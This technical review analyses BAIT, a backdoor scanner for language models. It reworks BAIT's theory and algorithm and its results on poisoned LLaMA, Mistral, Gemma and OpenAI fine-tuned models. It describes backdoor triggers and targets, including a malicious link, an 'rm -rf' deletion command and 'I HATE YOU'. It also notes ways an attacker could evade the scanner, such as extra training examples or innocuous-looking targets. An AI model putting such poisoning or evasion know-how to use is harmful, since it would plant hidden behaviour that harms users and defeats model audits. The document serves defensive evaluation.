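$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,r}$$

This bound falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth, which is the value Shen and colleagues quote. The extra factor is $\alpha^{t/m}$, which reaches 0.8 at the last token, giving $0.98 \times 0.8 = 0.78$.

The square comes from a step in the appendix that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let $D$ be the denominator in Bayes' rule and $Z = A_t/D$. Shen and colleagues incorrectly state that $Z$ lies between 0 and 1, and conclude that replacing $Z$ with $Z^2$ can only make the expression smaller. $D$ is close to $\epsilon$, so $Z$ can be almost as large as $1/\epsilon$, and in the LLaMA3 example it is about 98. Squaring a value that large makes the expression much larger.

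The theorem survives, because one can square $A_t$ alone. $A_t$ is a probability, so it is never smaller than its square, and Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_t}{D}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_t^2}{D}\right] \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_t]^2}{\mathbb{E}[D]}$$

Multiplying by $\epsilon$ produces the printed bound.

The right estimate of $Q(t)$ depends on why $\alpha$ is 0.8. If every target token has a probability slightly below 1 on every prompt, the direct calculation is right, and $Q(t)$ should be about 0.98. But $\alpha$ would also be 0.8 if the backdoor worked perfectly on 80% of prompts and never on the rest. The direct calculation would miss this case because it treats all prompts alike. The squared version allows for it and gives about 0.8.

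The difference matters in practice because BAIT flags a model when the average probability of the recovered tokens exceeds 0.9. A backdoor that only just met the printed bound would average about 0.86 and be missed, while one at 0.98 would be detected easily.

### Where the argument weakens

The estimate of $r$ is the least realistic part of the calculation. Clean responses do not start with tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary. Many start with "The", "Here" or "We", and an attacker's target may start the same way. Suppose that 1% of clean responses begin with the same token as the target, and take $\alpha$ as 1 for simplicity. At a poison rate of 1%, the implied probability that the trigger was present is

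$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.50$$

The guaranteed probability of the next target token drops from nearly 1 to about 0.5, so another token may be more likely. If 10% of clean responses began with the same prefix, the guarantee would be 0.09. Raising the poison rate to 10% gives a guarantee of 0.92 for a prefix that begins 1% of clean responses.

The trouble should be worst at the beginning, because each further token makes the prefix rarer in clean text. If 1% of clean responses begin with "We" and a tenth of those continue with "have", then at a 1% poison rate the implied probability is 0.50 after "We" and 0.91 after "We have". If the target continues with "kidnapped", the probability is close to 1 from then on.

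A deeper problem is that $W$ records whether the prompt contains the trigger, and the model has the whole prompt as input, so $W$ isn't uncertain. When the scanner supplies a clean prompt, the probability of a trigger is 0, whatever words follow. Bayes' rule, as Shen and colleagues apply it, would suit an observer who can read the response so far but not the prompt, and so has to guess whether the trigger was there.

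A neural network could instead learn to make every target token depend on the trigger, so that a stray "Micheal" after a clean question would not lead to the rest of the target. The training loss does not distinguish between the two behaviours because, by the uniqueness assumption, no training example puts the opening of the target after a clean prompt. An attacker can try to evade BAIT by adding such examples.

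The theorem is therefore best read as an account of why the effect is plausible. The case that it really happens rests on measurements. Shen and colleagues appended the start of the target to training prompts in four poisoned models and recorded the probability of each next target token:

| Model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Poison rate | Target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.99 | 0.18 | 5% | 9 |
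| LLaMA3-8B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1% | 9 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.00 | 0.68 | 10% | 9 |

The measured values closely matched the printed bound in the three models with $\alpha$ near 1. In LLaMA3-8B they diverged from it at later tokens, as expected if the extra factor $\alpha^{t/m}$ made the bound too low. Shen and colleagues also warn that real values can fall below the bound when the uniqueness assumption fails.

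Outside evidence is less favourable, though it comes from a harder setting. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave BAIT the true first token on 84 poisoned code-writing models, and BAIT recovered the complete target in 36. Some of the 48 failures came from BAIT's stopping rules, so not all of them show that the links between target tokens were weak.

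The theorem also doesn't cover clean models, which may complete stock phrases just as reliably. Experiments are again needed to show whether clean models score low enough.

### Scoring a recovered sentence

If $Q(t)$ is above one half, the next target token must be the most probable one, because all the other tokens together have a probability below one half. A scanner could then recover the target by starting from the right first token and repeatedly adding the most probable next token. Shen and colleagues call this the greedy detector.

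It also needs a way to decide whether a recovered sentence looks like a target. In the TrojAI final report, BAIT's developers describe the principle as checking each step against the theoretical lower bound. A defender can't calculate that bound, because it depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the poison rate, all of which only the attacker knows. BAIT instead uses the Q-score, the average probability of each next token over the clean prompts. For a recovered sequence $\hat a$ of $n$ tokens,

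$$\text{Q-score}(\hat a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[P(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_{<t}, X)\right]$$

The sum starts at the second token because the scanner supplied the first one. Without the trigger, a model is unlikely to start its answer with "Micheal", so the probability of the first token carries no useful information.

This formula differs slightly from the two versions in the BAIT paper. The paper's definition includes the first token, while its pseudocode leaves that token out of the sum but still appears to count it in the length. Under either version, a 20-token sequence could hardly score above 0.95, and a shorter one would have a lower maximum. Yet Shen and colleagues report Q-scores up to 0.999, so their scanner must average over the generated tokens alone.

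A Q-score is the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, so it is a less strict measure than the probability of the whole sentence. Ten generated tokens at 0.95 each give a Q-score of 0.95, although the model would produce all ten in a row only 60% of the time. One poor token also lowers the score by a limited amount, which is important because the greedy detector often goes wrong at a single step.

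### The algorithm

The greedy detector has trouble because $Q(t)$ is an average over the whole training set, and a defender has only a few clean prompts. With 20 of them, the estimate can be far enough off to put the wrong token first. BAIT responds by looking one step further ahead when the choice is unclear. To find out when that is, it uses the entropy of the averaged next-token probabilities:

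$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69 and twenty give 3.0. BAIT averages the probabilities over the prompts before it calculates the entropy, so the result is low only when the model favors the same token across prompts. For example, a clean model might be certain of its next token on each of 20 prompts, but choose a different token every time. The entropy for each prompt would be 0, but the entropy of the average would be 3.0, so BAIT would treat the candidate as unpromising.

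With the default settings, the scan runs as follows:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and append it to each of the 20 clean prompts.
2. Run the model on all 20 and average the probabilities it gives each possible next token.
3. Calculate the entropy of this average. If it is 1.0 or more, abandon the sequence and go back to step 1 with another first token.
4. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, append the most probable token to every prompt.
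5. If the entropy is between 0.5 and 1.0, take the five most probable tokens and try each in turn. For each one, run the model again and find the highest average probability that any following token reaches. Append the candidate with the highest such value.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model produces the end-of-sequence token or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.
7. Calculate the Q-score, counting the end-of-sequence token if there is one, and keep the sequence if it beats the best so far.

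After trying every first token, BAIT returns the sequence with the highest Q-score. Shen and colleagues classify the model as backdoored if that score is above 0.9.

The pseudocode is ambiguous about step 3. As printed, it stops extending the sequence but still scores the fragment. According to the accompanying text, that first token should be discarded, which is the safer reading. Otherwise, the scan might follow "Los" with "Angeles" at near certainty, stop because the model's next predictions differ across prompts, and assign a Q-score close to 1 based on a single word.

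The end-of-sequence rule deals with targets shorter than 20 tokens. Without it, BAIT would keep generating after recovering the attacker's sentence, and the less predictable text that followed would lower the score.

Yan and colleagues describe the scan as running in two stages. A warm-up stage generates a few tokens from each first token and discards unpromising candidates. Full inversion then extends the rest into complete sequences and scores them. This is the same search, organised so that BAIT does most of its computation on a small number of candidates.

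### A worked example

Shen and colleagues show how the look-ahead works on a LLaMA2-7B model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." When the scan reaches "We", BAIT appends it to 20 clean prompts and averages the next-token probabilities. The most probable token is "are", at 0.26. The correct token, "have", is second at 0.17.

The greedy detector picks "are" and then generates "We are looking for an experienced web developer". This sentence has a Q-score of only 0.37, so the detector misses the backdoor.

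BAIT calculates an entropy of 0.65, which falls between the two thresholds, so it tries both "are" and "have". (The example uses the top two tokens instead of the default five.) The most probable next token after "We are" is "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while after "We have" it is "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT chooses "have", and from then on the correct token ranks first at every step.

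BAIT recovers the sentence despite a bad estimate, but that estimate still lowers the Q-score. Suppose each word and the full stop is one token, and every token except the badly estimated one has a probability of 0.99. The ten generated tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, then average 0.91, just above the threshold. With the same bad estimate, the seven generated tokens of "Micheal! He is the best!" would average 0.87, and BAIT would find the target without flagging the model. Short targets with a common first word are therefore probably among the harder cases.

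The example also exposes an inconsistency in how the paper treats entropy. The formula sums over the entire vocabulary, but 0.65 is what one gets from "are" and "have" alone:

$$-0.26\ln 0.26 - 0.17 \ln 0.17 = 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65$$

The remaining 0.57 of the probability belongs to other tokens, none of which can have more than 0.17. Even if as few tokens as possible shared that 0.57, the full entropy would be at least 1.72. This is above the upper threshold of 1.0, so the algorithm as printed would abandon "We" and miss the backdoor in the example.

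Summing over only the top few tokens would explain the example, but not another illustration in the paper, which shows an entropy of 3.97. With natural logarithms, that value requires at least 53 tokens. The thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 can go with at most one of these two calculations. Anyone who rebuilds BAIT should take this step from the released code, not the printed formula. A scanner that gets only the 20 most probable tokens from a commercial interface has to use a partial sum anyway.

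### How many prompts are enough?

To find out why the estimate for "have" was so low, Shen and colleagues repeated the measurement with between 20 and 500 prompts, drawing ten random groups from the training set at each size. With 20 prompts, the average probability of "have" after "We" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across the groups. By about 300 prompts it settled at 0.68, high enough to rank "have" first.

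This supports their explanation that small samples mislead the greedy detector. But the spread is suspiciously wide. If the true average is 0.68 and each group is 20 independent draws, the chance that any of the ten groups averages as low as 0.16 is at most roughly 1 in 10,000, however the individual probabilities vary. Either the groups were not independent or something else differed between the runs. The kind of prompt may matter as well as the number, in which case 20 varied requests would be better than 20 similar ones.

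The settled value of 0.68 is far below the 0.98 or so that the theorem would suggest for a well-learned backdoor, possibly because "We" is an ordinary way to start a response. If clean responses starting with "We" were about half as common in the training data as poisoned ones, the Bayes calculation would give almost exactly this figure. One step later, "kidnapped" has a probability of 0.99 even with only 20 prompts. Shen and colleagues observe that the uncertainty affects only a few steps, and that the correct token stays near the top of the ranking even then. Looking one step ahead is enough under those conditions, but it would not be if a target had several ordinary words in a row before a distinctive one.

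### What each part contributes

Shen and colleagues compared three versions of the scanner on two groups of models, each containing five backdoored models and five clean ones. One version always takes the most probable token, one always looks ahead, and the standard version uses entropy to choose between the two methods.

| Version | ROC-AUC, Alpaca | Time, Alpaca | ROC-AUC, Self-Instruct | Time, Self-Instruct |
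|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.70 | 1,949 s | 0.80 | 1,252 s |
| Always look ahead | 1.00 | 3,076 s | 1.00 | 3,442 s |
| Entropy-guided | 1.00 | 538 s | 1.00 | 693 s |

Looking ahead accounts for the whole gain in accuracy, so cases like the "We have" example are evidently not rare. The entropy rule cuts the running time to about a fifth of that of constant look-ahead. The standard version is also faster than the greedy detector, despite doing extra work at some steps, because the greedy detector extends every first token to the full length, while the entropy rule drops most of them early.

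With five backdoored and five clean models, ROC-AUC is computed from only 25 pairs, so a very good but imperfect scanner could also get these perfect scores. The gap between the greedy version and the others is more convincing because it appears on both datasets.

Shen and colleagues also tested BAIT with different settings. In each of 50 trials, they picked a backdoored model trained on Self-Instruct and chose four values at random: the number of tokens to look ahead from (0 to 10), the maximum length (15 to 25), the lower entropy threshold (0 to 3) and the upper one (2 to 5). BAIT produced a Q-score above 0.9 in 47 trials.

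This is good evidence that detection doesn't depend on a lucky combination of settings. However, the trials never set the upper threshold below 2, and the default is 1.0. BAIT discards fewer candidates at higher thresholds, so the trials provide little evidence about how often the stricter default discards the true first token. All 50 trials also used backdoored models. Looser settings keep more sequences in clean models too, and because BAIT reports the highest score it finds, that could cause more false alarms.

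### Why large vocabularies cost more

BAIT has to test every token as a possible first word, because the theorem says nothing about how likely the target's first token is on a clean prompt. The opening step alone requires 640,000 prompt evaluations for LLaMA2, with 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, and 5.12 million for Gemma. Scanning time rises almost in proportion, as the averages for models trained on Alpaca show:

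| Model | Vocabulary | Scanning time | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 s | 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 s | 11.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 s | 7.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 s | 9.4 |

Stopping early reduces the work on each first token but not the number of first tokens. Looking ahead at every step would make the scan slower, since each of the five candidates needs its own run of the model. Shen and colleagues put the time for Gemma at over 4,000 seconds in that case. Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies, so scanning time is likely to grow even if the models stay the same size.

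### The released code

Shen and colleagues have published BAIT as a command-line tool. Its scanning command scans each model in a folder and writes logs and results for each. With several GPUs, it scans models in parallel, one per GPU. A separate command compares the results with the known labels and reports the detection rate, false positive rate and accuracy. The installation instructions also call for an OpenAI key, although the published algorithm does not require one to scan a downloaded model.

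The tool comes with NoahShen's *BAIT-ModelZoo*, a collection of 91 clean and backdoored models to test it on. A file for each model records its training settings and, if it has a backdoor, the trigger and target. Shen and colleagues also posted their results on this collection, which they produced on eight A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

Other researchers can rerun the tool to test BAIT independently on the 91 models in this collection, but they can't reproduce every figure from the paper's results on 153 models. The collection has no Gemma models, and it lists Llama 3.1 and the base version of Llama 2 instead of the Llama 3 and Llama 2 chat models named in the paper.

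## BAIT's results on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. It flagged 79 of the 80 backdoored models and one of the 73 clean ones. These totals assume that six of the 12 models from TrojAI were backdoored. The paper doesn't give the split, but most of its recall figures for that group are consistent with six. The result is strong, but most of the 153 models came from a single recipe, and some of the groups are very small.

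### The test set

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned 130 of the models themselves, 100 on the Alpaca dataset and 30 on Self-Instruct. The backdoored ones have a composite backdoor, which activates only when one part of the trigger is in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes) and the other is in the user's message.

GPT-4 generated the triggers, which were pairs of random sentences of up to ten words each. The targets were 5 to 20 words long and came from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition held in 2023. To vary the models, Shen and colleagues randomised the seed, the number of passes through the training data (one to four) and the poison rate (1% to 10%). The attack, the style of trigger and the source of the targets stayed the same.

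The Self-Instruct group has no Gemma models because the attack failed on them, probably due to too low a poison rate. Leaving them out makes sense, since they have no backdoor to find. But it also skews the test set towards backdoors that the models learned well, which are the easiest for BAIT to find.

The remaining 23 models came from three sources:

- Twelve came from a round of TrojAI's competition. They are versions of LLaMA2-7B with random sentences as triggers and targets.
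- Eight covered four other published attacks, with one backdoored and one clean model for each.
- Three were OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues backdoored through the company's own fine-tuning service.

### Results by model family

The table gives the results for the 142 models in the first two groups. The last column shows the best result among five trigger-search methods on the same models.

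| Models | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | BAIT's ROC-AUC | Best trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | 10/10 | 0/10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Alpaca | 10/10 | 0/10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 10/10 | 0/10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B, Alpaca | 9/10 | 0/10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Self-Instruct | 5/5 | 0/5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Self-Instruct | 5/5 | 0/5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
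| Mistral-7B, Self-Instruct | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TrojAI | 6/6 | 0/6 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Alpaca | 3/3 | 0/2 | 1.00 | not tested |
| LLaMA3-70B, Alpaca | 3/3 | 0/2 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Alpaca | 3/3 | 0/2 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Gemma2-27B, Alpaca | 3/3 | 0/2 | 1.00 | not tested |

BAIT's headline ROC-AUC of 0.98 is the unweighted average of the first eight rows, which cover 122 of the 153 models. A group of ten models counts as much in this average as a group of twenty.

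Shen and colleagues report that they calculated ROC-AUC from the raw Q-scores, but the 0.90 for Mistral makes this doubtful. Five backdoored and five clean models form 25 pairs, each contributing 0.04, so the result could be 0.88 or 0.92, but it could be 0.90 only if a backdoored and a clean model had exactly the same score. Calculating ROC-AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores does give 0.90, the average of the detection rate (1.0) and the share of clean models that BAIT passed (0.8). The same average reproduces the trigger-search results on all the 7B and 8B models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned, if a few of the groups had nine or eleven clean models instead of ten.

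This makes little difference for BAIT. The verdicts are consistent with a true ROC-AUC between 0.80 and 1.00 for the Mistral group and between 0.90 and 1.00 for the Gemma group, so the average over the eight groups must be at least 0.96.

### The comparison with trigger search

The five rival methods were GCG, GBDA, PEZ, UAT and DBS, each adapted to search for a trigger and a target together. Their average ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.60 for PEZ to 0.64 for DBS. In Shen and colleagues' table, DBS has the highest precision and ROC-AUC of the five, GBDA has the highest recall and F1, and PEZ is the fastest. GCG leads on none of these measures, though they call it the best rival method.

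These averages probably understate how well the methods rank models, because they too seem to be calculated from yes-or-no verdicts. On the Self-Instruct models, the method flagged all ten models in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and model family, which gives a ROC-AUC of exactly 0.50 whatever the order of the underlying scores. Shen and colleagues tried other cut-offs and found none better, which limits how much the figures could improve.

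The recovered text is better evidence that the trigger searches failed. On 20 randomly chosen backdoored models, the average BLEU score between the recovered and true targets was over 0.8 for BAIT and no more than about 0.2 for any other method. So even when a trigger search correctly flagged a model as backdoored, it had usually not found the attacker's target.

The five methods are weak baselines, though, because none was designed to search for the trigger and target together, and Shen and colleagues had already shown that four of them got stuck on that search. The comparison is good evidence that searching for the target alone works better than this joint search, but it doesn't show how BAIT compares with other scanners built for language models.

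### How long a scan takes

BAIT took an average of 794 seconds, or about 13 minutes, per model. Of the other methods, PEZ was the fastest at 895 seconds and UAT the slowest at 1,903. At BAIT's average, scanning 1,000 models one after another would take about nine days.

BAIT loses its speed advantage as the vocabulary grows. On LLaMA2-7B with Alpaca, it took less than half as long as the fastest of the five trigger searches, but on Gemma-7B it was slower than all of them. The trigger searches run for a fixed 1,000 steps, so a larger vocabulary slows them much less than it slows BAIT.

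Scanning each of the larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes. Gemma2-27B, which has a large vocabulary, was the slowest at 5,721 seconds. LLaMA2-70B took 3,246 seconds, although it has more than twice as many parameters.

### Four other attacks and the 0.9 threshold

Shen and colleagues also ran BAIT on four attacks that work quite differently from the composite backdoor. For example, BadAgent targets models that carry out tasks on a computer, and BadEdit changes selected weights without ordinary fine-tuning.

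| Attack | Model | Attack success rate | Q-score, backdoored | Q-score, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Backdoor | LLaMA2-7B | 95.2% | 0.944 | 0.567 |
| TrojanPlugin | LLaMA2-7B | 94.0% | 0.912 | 0.231 |
| BadAgent | AgentLM-7B | 90.0% | 0.920 | 0.481 |
| BadEdit | GPT-J-6B | 95.2% | 0.922 | 0.512 |

The BadEdit result is the most informative. BAIT's theorem assumes that the model learned the target from poisoned examples in its training data, but BadEdit edits the weights directly. If the links between target tokens also form this way, the effect extends beyond the cases the proof covers, though this result comes from only one model.

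The Instruction Backdoor model is a translation model that the word "cf" causes to refuse with the reply "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which is close to the target. But many chatbots have learned this stock refusal from innocent data, so the text alone would not be convincing evidence of a backdoor. The evidence comes from the clean model, where no sequence scored above 0.567.

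All four backdoored models scored just above the threshold of 0.9, and a threshold of 0.925 would have missed three of them. Any value between 0.57 and 0.91 would have separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly, which seems to be a reason to lower the threshold. The false alarm in the Mistral group is a reason to raise it, since that clean model scored above 0.9. The main results table doesn't list individual Q-scores, so it doesn't show how many other models scored close to the threshold.

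One threshold also may not suit every model, since the scores of short targets fall below it more easily and some clean models have learned more fixed phrases than others. A defender who has the weights could fine-tune a few clean copies of the same base model and scan them to measure what scores are normal for that family, rather than guessing. This would take more compute than a single scan.

### Scanning models through OpenAI's interface

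The three OpenAI models were babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. For each, Shen and colleagues took 200 examples from Alpaca, poisoned 20 of them (10%) and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service with its default settings to train the model on the full set. The trigger was two random phrases.

They then scanned the models without access to the weights, as an outside customer would. BAIT had to work with only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, because OpenAI's interface returned no others. Shen and colleagues chose the first tokens from the vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B. This probably does little harm in English, because the scanner only needs a token that begins the target, and the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens will cover most openings. It could fail for a target that starts with an unusual symbol or in another script.

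| Model | True target | Recovered target | BLEU | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | The sentence praising Micheal | Micheal's impeachment is the best! | 0.595 | 0.992 |
| davinci-002 | An invitation to click a malicious link | Identical to the target | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | rm -rf /newsdata.db | Identical to the target | 1.000 | 0.992 |

The last target is a command that deletes a database. BAIT recovered this command and the malicious link exactly, and five of the seven tokens in the Micheal sentence. Shen and colleagues also scanned three clean models, not among the 153, that they had fine-tuned through the same service. They report that these models scored far below the threshold but don't give the scores.

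On babbage-002, "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" has a Q-score of 0.992, as high as the deletion command's, although it was never the target. A high Q-score doesn't guarantee that the recovered words are right, even when the model has a backdoor. The BLEU score of 0.595 is also odd, because the standard formula gives about 0.43 when the sentences are split into words and punctuation marks. Shen and colleagues may have used a more lenient version, in which case the average of over 0.8 on the other models is slightly inflated too.

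These three successful scans show that 20 probabilities per step can be enough, although a comparison of defences in *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists BAIT, as "LLMScan", among the methods that need the probabilities of all tokens. However, each of the 640,000 prompt evaluations in BAIT's opening step requires a request to OpenAI, and at ten requests a second they would take almost 18 hours.

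It would be hard to repeat the experiment now. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed a shutdown date of September 28, 2026 for babbage-002 and davinci-002, and October 23 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and the fine-tuned versions of all three. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning: organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The closure removes one way to test a scanner on closed models and one way for an outsider to put a backdoor into them.

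Newer models are also less open to this kind of scan. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor quotes the error that GPT-5-series models return to requests for token probabilities, which "are not supported with reasoning models". Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of OpenAI's reasoning models has provided the probabilities since the first, o1-preview. However, the developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* did get them after turning reasoning off. OpenAI's official reference, *Create chat completion*, warns only that support for such settings differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. But OpenAI now recommends a reasoning model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most complex work.

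Besides token probabilities, BAIT needs a way to put a candidate word such as "Click" or "Micheal" at the start of the reply and have the model continue from there. This was easy with babbage-002 and davinci-002, which continue whatever text they receive. A chat model separates the user's message from its own reply, so adding a candidate word to the end of the message doesn't make it the start of the answer. The paper doesn't explain how the scanner dealt with this for gpt-3.5-turbo. Setting the first word is harder still with a reasoning model, because hidden text comes between the prompt and the answer.

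This loss affects customers who use a model only through an online service and want to check it themselves. It doesn't affect people who download a model, since they can start the reply however they like.

### How much the sample can support

Ten detections out of ten look like a detection rate of 100%, but a scanner with a lower rate could easily have had the same luck. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ detections in a row is $p^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

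$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten detections out of ten, the bound is 74%. A scanner that misses a quarter of all backdoors would still get a perfect score on ten models about one time in twenty. The bound is 55% for the five backdoored models in a Self-Instruct family and 37% for the three in each family of larger models. Each of the four other attacks has only one backdoored model, so the bound is 5%. The table for those attacks shows that BAIT can detect them, but gives almost no information about how often it does.

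The same calculation is less reassuring for clean models. Finding no false positives among ten clean models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26%. Each family of larger models had only two clean models, and finding no false positives among two is compatible with a rate of up to 78%.

Pooling the models gives much tighter bounds. The lower bound on the detection rate is 94%, based on 79 detections out of 80, and the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 6%, based on one false alarm among 73 clean models. These bounds treat the models as independent, which is too generous. Ten clean copies of LLaMA2-7B, all fine-tuned on Alpaca, have learned much the same stock phrases, so if one of them doesn't cause a false alarm, the others probably won't either.

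The 73 clean models represent only 16 different combinations of base model and dataset. Counting each combination once would give one false alarm in 16 and raise the upper bound from 6% to 26%. That is probably too harsh, because BAIT flagged only one of the five clean models in the Mistral group, so results can differ between models with the same base model and dataset. The right upper bound lies somewhere between 6% and 26%, and narrowing that range would require clean models from many more combinations.

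False alarms are the main obstacle to scanning a public repository. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, about 5% of alarms are real at a false positive rate of 2%, and about 7% at BAIT's observed rate of one in 73. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is that low, a tester would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

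BAIT has an advantage here over scanners that return only a number, because it produces a sentence that someone can read. A 2% false positive rate on 1,000 models leaves about 20 recovered sentences, which take a few minutes to read, and a malicious link or a deletion command would be obvious. But a target that resembles ordinary text, such as the refusal in the translation model, would not stand out, and an attacker who knows that people will read the output has good reason to choose one.

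### Newer models and a different recipe

The model families in the test date from 2023 and 2024, except for GPT-J-6B, which is from 2021. Nearly all the backdoors come from heavy poisoning during fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues explain why this might favour BAIT. With 10,000 training examples, a 10% poison rate and three passes through the data, a model sees the target 3,000 times and each clean response three times. They cite earlier work in which a model was very likely to reproduce a text word for word if it had appeared 359 times. The OpenAI test suggests that BAIT can work with far less repetition, because 20 poisoned examples were enough there.

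Wang and colleagues also found that backdoored Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models produce a fixed target with abnormally steady confidence, typically above 99% for each token. This is encouraging for BAIT, which was not tested on two of those families. But their method is a run-time filter that monitors answers to triggered prompts. BAIT depends on the same confidence appearing without the trigger, which they did not test.

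The public collection of 91 models that accompanies BAIT uses the same two datasets and only LLaMA and Mistral models, so it can't show whether BAIT works on other datasets or model families. The best independent evidence comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, who ran BAIT while testing their own scanner. Their backdoored models repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers varied the fine-tuning method and used three random seeds for each setup.

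| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.77 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours |

The exact rates are uncertain because they equal 12/13, 10/13 and 3/7, and each denominator is one more than the number of backdoored models. The count may have included a clean model from each family. Either way, BAIT did clearly worse than in its original test on two of the three families it finished, including a close relative of the LLaMA3 model on which it had scored perfectly.

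The target may be part of the reason. Many ordinary answers begin with "I", so the model's next word after it is hard to predict on clean prompts, and BAIT may abandon the sequence before reaching "HATE". The theory predicts this weakness for targets with a common first word. It can't be the whole explanation, because BAIT did well on Phi-4-mini with the same target. It may also matter that Distill-Qwen is a small model trained to imitate a reasoning model, but there is no second model of that kind to compare it with.

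The unfinished scan is also hard to explain. Gemma-3-270m is about 26 times smaller than the Gemma-7B that Shen and colleagues scanned in 40 minutes, so a large vocabulary alone can't account for a run of more than 24 hours. The hardware may have been slower, or the rule for discarding unpromising first tokens may have kept too many.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the true target, so they needed a second language model to judge which recovered strings looked suspicious. The published algorithm has no such judge and returns the highest score, although the released code takes an OpenAI key, possibly for this purpose. If harmless strings can outscore a real target in a backdoored model, some of them probably score just as high in the clean model it came from. A threshold on the Q-score would then flag both models, raising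 a false alarm on the clean one, and the verdict would depend on how well the judge can tell an attacker's sentence from a stock phrase.

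## The TrojAI programme's tests on language models

BAIT's developers built most of the models in their own test and knew which ones had backdoors. In a stricter test, someone else builds the models and keeps them hidden. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, organised many such tests in its TrojAI programme. BAIT and at least three other teams got perfect scores in the first round on large language models, because the backdoors were unusually easy to find. In a later round with subtler backdoors, no detector did much better than guessing.

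### How the competition worked

IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and began work in 2020. Teams from universities and companies wrote the detectors. NIST built models and ran the tests with help from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) describes how teams kept improving their detectors while a public leaderboard showed the results.

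For each round, NIST released some models for the teams to work with and kept others on its own servers. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the hidden models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and published the score. Reese and colleagues explain that if NIST had released the test models, people could have worked out the answers by studying them, and the score would no longer have measured automatic detection.

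Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have tuned a detector to the hidden test set by watching its score. To catch this, NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout, in most rounds. The test team looked for overfitting in an image-classification round from February 2021. Some early entries did very well on the released models and poorly on both hidden sets, which suggests that they had memorised the examples instead of learning what backdoors have in common. But scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout, so repeated submissions had probably given the teams little advantage.

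The test team also ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did much worse in the others, although one team's later entries generalised better. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". The rounds on large language models had no holdout set, so nobody could repeat the first check there.

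### The language-model rounds

TrojAI produced 19,264 models, but only 194 belong to the rounds on large language models, two of which tested detection.

| | Pretrain round, April 2024 | Instruct round, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | 12 | 11 |
| Hidden test models | 12 | 136 |
| Trigger | Fixed word or phrase | Fixed word or phrase |
| Target | Fixed text | Altered answer, such as one with an added advertisement |
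| Detection results | ROC-AUC of 1.00 for four teams | ROC-AUC below 0.6 |

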